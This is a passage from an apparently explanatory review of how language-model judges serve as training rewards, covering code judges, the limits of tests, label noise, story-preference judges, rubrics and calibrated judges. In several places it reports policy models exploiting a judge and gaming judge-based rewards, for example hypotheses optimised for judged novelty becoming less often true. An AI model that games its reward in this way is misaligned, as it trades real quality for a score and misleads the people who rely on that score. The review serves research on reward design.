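| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

A good judge did about as well as tests on these benchmarks, while a poor one did far worse even though it was comparable at selection. To guard against poor judgements, *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a judge alongside the model that writes the code. The code-writing model uses the judge's feedback only when the judge agrees with the test results for the current group of programs.

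#### A judge that explains its verdicts

For SWE-Critix, Hu and Chong had GPT-5.5 compare successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explain what made the difference. They adapted its explanations to single attempts and trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 of the adapted explanations. They then trained the judge using GRPO with an outcome reward on a much larger set of attempts that had test results but no explanations.

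| Judge | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | Under 1% | 57% |
| After distillation | 67% | 62% | 66% |
| After GRPO | 85% | 64% | 78% |
| Always answering "yes" | 100% | 0% | 66% |

Two-thirds of the test attempts were successful, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right two-thirds of the time. The distilled judge was no more accurate than that, but it had learned to recognise many failures, which the original model almost never did. GRPO then improved overall accuracy, mainly because the judge rejected fewer successful attempts. The gain was uneven across the three sources of attempts. On one source, the final judge was right 62% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have been right 68% of the time.

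If this judge supplied rewards, it would give them to 36% of failed attempts. Hu and Chong haven't yet tried it in that role or checked whether its reasons are sound. GPT-5.5 saw a successful attempt next to a failed one when it wrote the training explanations, but the trained judge sees only one attempt. The judge may therefore learn to assert causes of failure that are visible only in the comparison.

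Other judges check an agent's steps while it works. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 labels for possible actions at 6,000 steps. Checking about 3% of an agent's steps raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 9% extra cost. When a judge instead chose among three complete attempts, the success rate was 75.9%, at three and a half times the original cost. Always choosing the best attempt would have reached 82.2%. The standard deviations are around one point, so the advantage in success rate from checking steps is tentative, but the difference in cost is large.

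### What tests leave out

Even a correct "pass" label covers only what the tests check. METR had four maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents for three SWE-bench Verified projects, without telling them who had written each patch. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted.

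Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't resolve the issue, despite passing. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback. So newer agents, or the same agents with a round of review, might do better.

METR's reviewers had no separate category for security, and ordinary tests also tend to miss security flaws. For example, a login function that inserts the username directly into a database query passes tests that use normal names, but an attacker can type a "name" that changes the query.

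An outcome reward based on tests can train a judge to ignore such problems, because a judge that agreed with the maintainers would lose the reward on about half of the passing patches. Maintainers' decisions could be better labels, but they take far longer to collect than test results and, judging by the 68% figure, would probably be noisy too.

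## Judging open-ended work

A developer can't run tests on a story, an essay or a piece of advice, so people's opinions are usually the only labels available. People often disagree, even when they follow the same written standard. For *RECITE* (2026), ten experts used a fixed rubric to compare sets of eligibility criteria, and their agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, warns against treating one marker's grade as the truth.

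People can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. One reader may prefer a story for its ending and another for its humour, and such differences may inflate spurious rates like those on HelpSteer3. *PRIMEAPE* measures how fully a judge's rationale covers the points in a human one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at only 39.3 out of 100.

### How wrong labels weaken the reward

Suppose that a share e of the labels are wrong, at random. A judge that picks the better answer with probability a then earns the reward when both its verdict and the label are right, or when both are wrong. Its average reward is

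a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The same formula applies to unsound judging, which picks the better answer with probability g. Subtracting one average from the other gives

gap in reward = (1 − 2e)(a − g)

If 25% of the labels are wrong, the gap halves. The number of judgements needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so a developer needs about four times as many. This fourfold increase applies to judges whose accuracy is close to chance. The increase is larger for more accurate judges, because label errors also make their rewards more variable. For the earlier case of sound judging that is right 95% of the time, the table shows how many judgements of each kind it takes for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

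| Wrong labels | Gap multiplied by | Needed against coin tosses | Needed against a length cue that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 6 | 70 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 11 | 180 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 36 | 670 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 240 | 4,900 |

Since rollouts on the same pair share a label, the developer needs more labelled pairs or more reliable labels.

Disagreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of e. If two people make random errors independently, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which tests a screening system for environmental law, cites earlier research in which people agreed on about 80% of open-ended chat questions. If random error caused all the disagreement, about 11% of one person's labels would be wrong. Majority votes reduce such errors. If three people are each wrong 25% of the time, independently, their majority vote is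 wrong 16% of the time, which raises the reward gap from 50% to 69% of its full size.

### When no single label is right

Suppose that nobody makes a mistake, but 75% of readers prefer story A and 25% prefer story B. Labels from single readers then look exactly like labels with a 25% error rate. Asking the same readers again separates the two cases, because random mistakes change from one occasion to the next while tastes mostly stay the same. Asking more readers doesn't, since the votes split 75 to 25 either way.

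A majority vote removes random errors, but when people's tastes really differ, it only discards the minority's opinion. An outcome reward has a similar effect. If most people prefer response A, the judge gets the most reward by always choosing A, and a well-argued case for B usually gets none.

Differences of taste also tend to follow recognisable features, which makes them more harmful than random errors. Suppose a quarter of the labels come from people who always choose the longer answer, and everyone else considers the longer answer better 85% of the time. The first group changes only 3.75% of the labels (0.25 × 0.15). Random errors at that rate would reduce the reward gap between sound judging and always choosing the longer answer from 0.10 to 0.093. But all the changed labels favour the longer answer, so the gap falls to about 0.03. Random errors would have to affect about 36% of the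 labels to shrink it that much.

Judges can also be far more uniform than readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from a reasoning model with those from an alternative. People preferred the reasoning model's stories 58.0% of the time, while a group of five judges preferred them 98.3% of the time. Three of the five judges used the same Llama model, so the five judgements were not independent. Still, training a policy model with these judges would reward it as if nearly everyone shared a preference that only a small majority of people have.

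### Predicting which story readers prefer

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained judges on stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts and vote for the stories they like. One prompt asks for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the more popular of two responses, a woman sings to thunderous applause, then washes her hair with shampoo from the "microphone". In the other, Satan defeats God, and the scene turns out to be set in an asylum. The votes show which story readers preferred but not why.

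Votes also depend on how long a story has been online. The team therefore kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one, both stories had at least 10 votes, and their vote totals differed by at least 25%. The longer story had won in 65% of these pairs, so the team dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

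The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. Fein and colleagues also trained small scalar reward models on two less filtered sets, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% when pairs weren't matched by posting time and at 70% when they weren't balanced for length. The model trained without length balancing also strongly preferred the longer story.

The table shows how often several judges agreed with the votes.

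| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Scalar reward model, trained | 78% |
| Judge trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
| Judge trained to reason first, using GPT-4.1's rationales | 72% |

The trained judge scored five points higher than the best untrained one, though newer untrained models may have closed that gap. Teaching the judge to write reasons first lowered its score by six points, possibly because GPT-4.1, whose reasoning it learned to copy, was a weaker judge of these stories than a model trained on the votes. The reasoning judges improved with size, up to 74%, while the verdict-only ones did not. Fein and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning, which might have produced more useful reasons than copying did.

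They also checked which features of the judges' explanations correlated with correct verdicts. Accuracy was 14.8% higher when an explanation discussed the plot, but most other features made little difference.

A judge that predicts one forum's votes may not predict other readers' choices. Fein and colleagues had their scalar model rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the top story with the bottom one. People chose the top story 56.4% of the time, a small margin for stories ranked first and last of 64. The team also tested its best model on five other sets of writing comparisons, made up largely of AI-generated text and edited drafts. Guessing would score 50% on these sets, and the model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. The team acknowledges that votes can reflect timing, social dynamics or an author's reputation as well as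 the writing.

### Rating critiques of arguments

Expert ratings are harder to collect than votes, but a small number can be enough to improve a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes a judge for subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. The judge reads an argument and a critique of it, then rates the critique. Experts had rated the same critiques but written few comments, so there was little human reasoning for a judge to copy.

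The team removed the written reasoning. It asked Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 7.4. This takes one pass through the model and no random sampling.

Training raised the probability the model gave to the expert's rating and, to a lesser extent, to the digits on either side. A rating of 6 is therefore penalised only slightly when the expert gave 7, which suits uncertain labels. *RECITE* also found that graded ratings keep information that a yes-or-no decision loses. Its judge's agreement with experts was 0.69 on a five-level scale but only 0.29 on a yes-or-no scale.

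The team divided the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. In all five, training reduced the judge's error in ranking unseen critiques, closing about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. The judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote out its reasoning. These runs made three passes through the training data. On one of the five divisions, a longer run of twelve passes reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053, compared with 0.076 after three passes.

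Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques, especially those written by language models. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the experts rated at or near zero. The original model gave 29% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 10% of equally bad human-written ones. The trained judge gave none of them a score that high.

The original model may have mistaken fluent or confident writing for good argument. Another explanation is possible because judge models had filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset. The bad ones that remained may have been those that judges tend to overrate.

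The team had the critiques rewritten to test whether the trained judge had just learned new stylistic cues. The judge kept its advantage over the original model, which suggests that it wasn't relying on particular wording. On Mandarin translations, however, the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets. Longer training seems to help here too, as it reduced the error on translations from 0.098 to 0.055 on the one division tested.

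Besides keeping the same rating after a rewrite, a good judge should lower it when an edit breaks the argument. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges ignored both edits that shouldn't matter and edits that should. For example, a judge could pass the rewrite test by responding to a critique's topic without following its logic. A second test would break the argument while barely changing the wording, such as by reversing a premise, and check that the rating falls.

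### What a verdict without reasons can't provide

Both projects produced useful judges that write no reasons, so a judge can agree well with people without writing out its reasoning. This is plausible for stories, where readers may form an overall impression before they can explain it. Written reasoning seems more useful when the judge has something to work out and is able to do it. In the critique project, reasoning before the rating lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23% but the untrained Qwen model's by only 8%.

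Omitting a judge's rationale avoids unsound rationales, but the judge can still rely on a shortcut. Developers can find shortcuts by changing one feature of the work at a time, but only those that involve features they think to test.

Good agreement on fixed examples also doesn't guarantee a good reward, as Liu and colleagues found with their label-only judges. The critique project's researchers haven't yet trained a policy model with their judge, and they expect such a model to exploit the judge in many ways.

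A judge's reasons are most useful if someone checks whether they are sound, which is different from asking whether readers accept them. *DramaGrow* (2026), which tests judges of serial drama, had reviewers assess the judges' explanations separately from the accuracy of their verdicts. The explanations that reviewers accepted most often were also longer and contained more evidence, so reviewers may have accepted them partly because of their length.

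### Dividing the verdict with a rubric

A rubric, like a checklist for long work, replaces one overall impression with a list of stated criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns such a list into a reward for a policy model. Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

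The ordinary right-or-wrong reward is the special case with one criterion. With several criteria, two imperfect answers can earn different rewards, which gives GRPO a training signal.

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained policy models on medical and scientific questions. Models trained with its best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a medical test, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than models trained with a judge that gave each answer one overall score. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 0.30 to 0.39. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained with them. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of improved knowledge or reasoning. According to an earlier summary of the paper, rubrics also bring smaller judges closer to human preferences.

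Rubrics can also be useful when there is an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

#### How well judges apply the criteria

Judges often agree more with people when they have clear criteria. *GPBam* cites a study of legal answers in which scores based on separate criteria correlated at 0.78 with expert judgement, compared with 0.35 for ordinary pointwise scores. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), which tests assistants that serve groups of people, a judge checked 180 responses criterion by criterion. Its pass-or-fail results matched the majority of three annotators 88.9% of the time, slightly above the annotators' average agreement with each other (86.3%).

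Stated requirements don't always produce agreement, though. In *OCTAVE* (2026), a judge and a human tester checked 241 requirements in AI-generated browser games and agreed on only 61.8%. Chance would have produced about 48% agreement, given how often each passed a requirement. In 81 of the 92 disagreements, the judge failed a requirement that the human passed. A requirement such as "the enemies get faster" may be clear but hard to confirm without playing the game well enough to see it happen.

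A judge may also base its ratings on the numbers on a scale rather than the descriptions attached to them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested seven judges by reversing the scale, so that a low number meant a good answer. Averaging the ratings from both directions reduced the bias without lowering agreement with people, but it requires twice as many judgements.

#### Who writes the rubric

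Rubric scores still depend on taste, because someone has to choose the criteria and their weights. For the user who froze during a presentation, a rubric might give 3 points for empathy, 2 for a practical next step and 2 for a correct explanation of the anxiety. Response A offers sympathy and practical advice, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. Response B explains the anxiety and suggests practice, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57. If empathy is worth only 1 point, the same findings from the judge give A 0.60 and B 0.80, so B becomes the preferred answer.

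A policy model may also neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. For example, *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) optimised a system for writing hypotheses about machine-learning experiments with known results, using a judge's scores as the objective. The scores improved mainly because the judge found the hypotheses more novel, but a smaller share of them were true. Among hypotheses of the same type, that share fell from 89% to 52% with Claude Opus, from 65% to 49% with Claude Sonnet, and from 66% to 62% with a GPT model. These results come from a single optimisation run, so other runs might turn out differently.

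A rubric makes the standard visible, so people can object to it, but it doesn't make the judge hard to exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy models exploited the judge even though it had written criteria.

### Judges that state how sure they are

Some developers keep a single overall verdict and try to calibrate the judge, so that 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct.

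A judge's scores are often a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a question about which dragons nest in certain coastal mountains. The system answered correctly, but the judge gave it the lowest score, 1, while a human reviewer gave it 4. A score like the judge's looks certain but is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The paper points out that researchers usually check how often a judge agrees with people, not whether its confidence is justified.

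Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a calibrated judge as a reward. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. They asked it whether an answer was correct, repeated the question with the two options in the opposite order, and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probabilities with a two-parameter formula:

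logit(r) = 1.04 × logit(p) − 0.56, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the judge's original probability and r is the reward. The adjustment makes the rewards more conservative, lowering 0.8 to about 0.71 and 0.5 to about 0.36. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted it to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then kept it fixed. Their tests on fixed data suggest about 100 labels would be enough.

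They used the reward to train a small model on mathematics problems, where they could compare it with an answer key.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary model's probability of "correct" | 75.5% |
| Specialised judge's probability of "correct" | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The specialised judge did as well as the answer key without seeing any reference answers. It beat the ordinary model by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the same calibration procedure to both, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration itself helped. Even a better-calibrated reward gave GRPO little to learn from in the 57% of groups where the policy got all eight answers right or all eight wrong.

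The judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 7 percentage points on answers the policy wrote during training, compared with 14 for the ordinary model.

#### Calibrated against what

Calibration holds only for material similar to the labelled examples. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy on just the problems it usually failed, the judge gave its answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. In a separate test on code, when the judge's unadjusted probability was above 90%, the answer was correct only 74% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities with 100 labelled programs reduced their average error on code from 14 to 9 percentage points.

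For open-ended work, there is the further problem of choosing the labels. A judge of stories could aim to predict the share of readers who prefer A. When readers split 75 to 25, "75% prefer A" is more informative than "A is better". A developer could train for this with the reward

R = 1 − (q − y)²

where q is the judge's stated probability that a reader prefers A, and y is 1 if the reader does and 0 otherwise. With this split, stating 0.75 earns 0.81 on average, while stating either 0.5 or 1 earns 0.75.

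A calibrated judge may be 75% confident for several reasons. Readers' tastes may differ, a quarter of the labels may be wrong, or the judge may not have understood the stories well enough to be more certain. We can't tell which from the number alone. The calibration also applies only to the kind of people who supplied the labels, so a judge calibrated on Reddit votes could be badly calibrated for literary editors.

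Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their reward only on mathematics, so its value for training on open-ended work is unknown. On existing preference pairs, a scalar reward model trained on 26 million pairs was more accurate than their judge, by 89% to 85% on RewardBench 2 and 95% to 89% on RM-Bench.

### High scores for inaccurate answers

Some answers contain facts that researchers can check but the judge doesn't know. Researchers can use these answers to study how a judge performs without an answer key. Systems that search documents before answering produce many of them.

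One common test is whether an answer is faithful to the documents it used. *Automated Call for Action* notes that a report can pass this test while citing the wrong legal condition, if the search returned that condition by mistake. Judges seem better at assessing faithfulness than correctness. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests an assistant for university policies, a judge and human raters scored answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores for support from the documents were almost equal (1.67 and 1.63), but the judge gave higher scores for correctness than the humans did (1.44 against 1.24).

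The choice of judge can change the result as much as a real improvement would. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compared its search system with a baseline on 20 topics. The system won 17.5% of the comparisons when one GPT-5.6 model was the judge and 45.0% when another judged the same answers.

The audit *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) shows that a judge can give higher scores to less accurate answers. It compared six systems on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. Claude Opus ranked all six in the right order when it had the reference answers. Qwen3-8B, which saw only the questions and the systems' answers, accepted 91.3% of the wrong answers from a system that worked from memory. It ranked that system first, ahead of more accurate systems that searched for evidence.

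A judge's average score can be accurate even when many of its verdicts are wrong. In the same audit, one judge estimated that 20.8% of all answers were correct, close to the true 20.4%. But it rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled out because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones. If these verdicts had been used as rewards, about a third of the rewarded answers would have been wrong.
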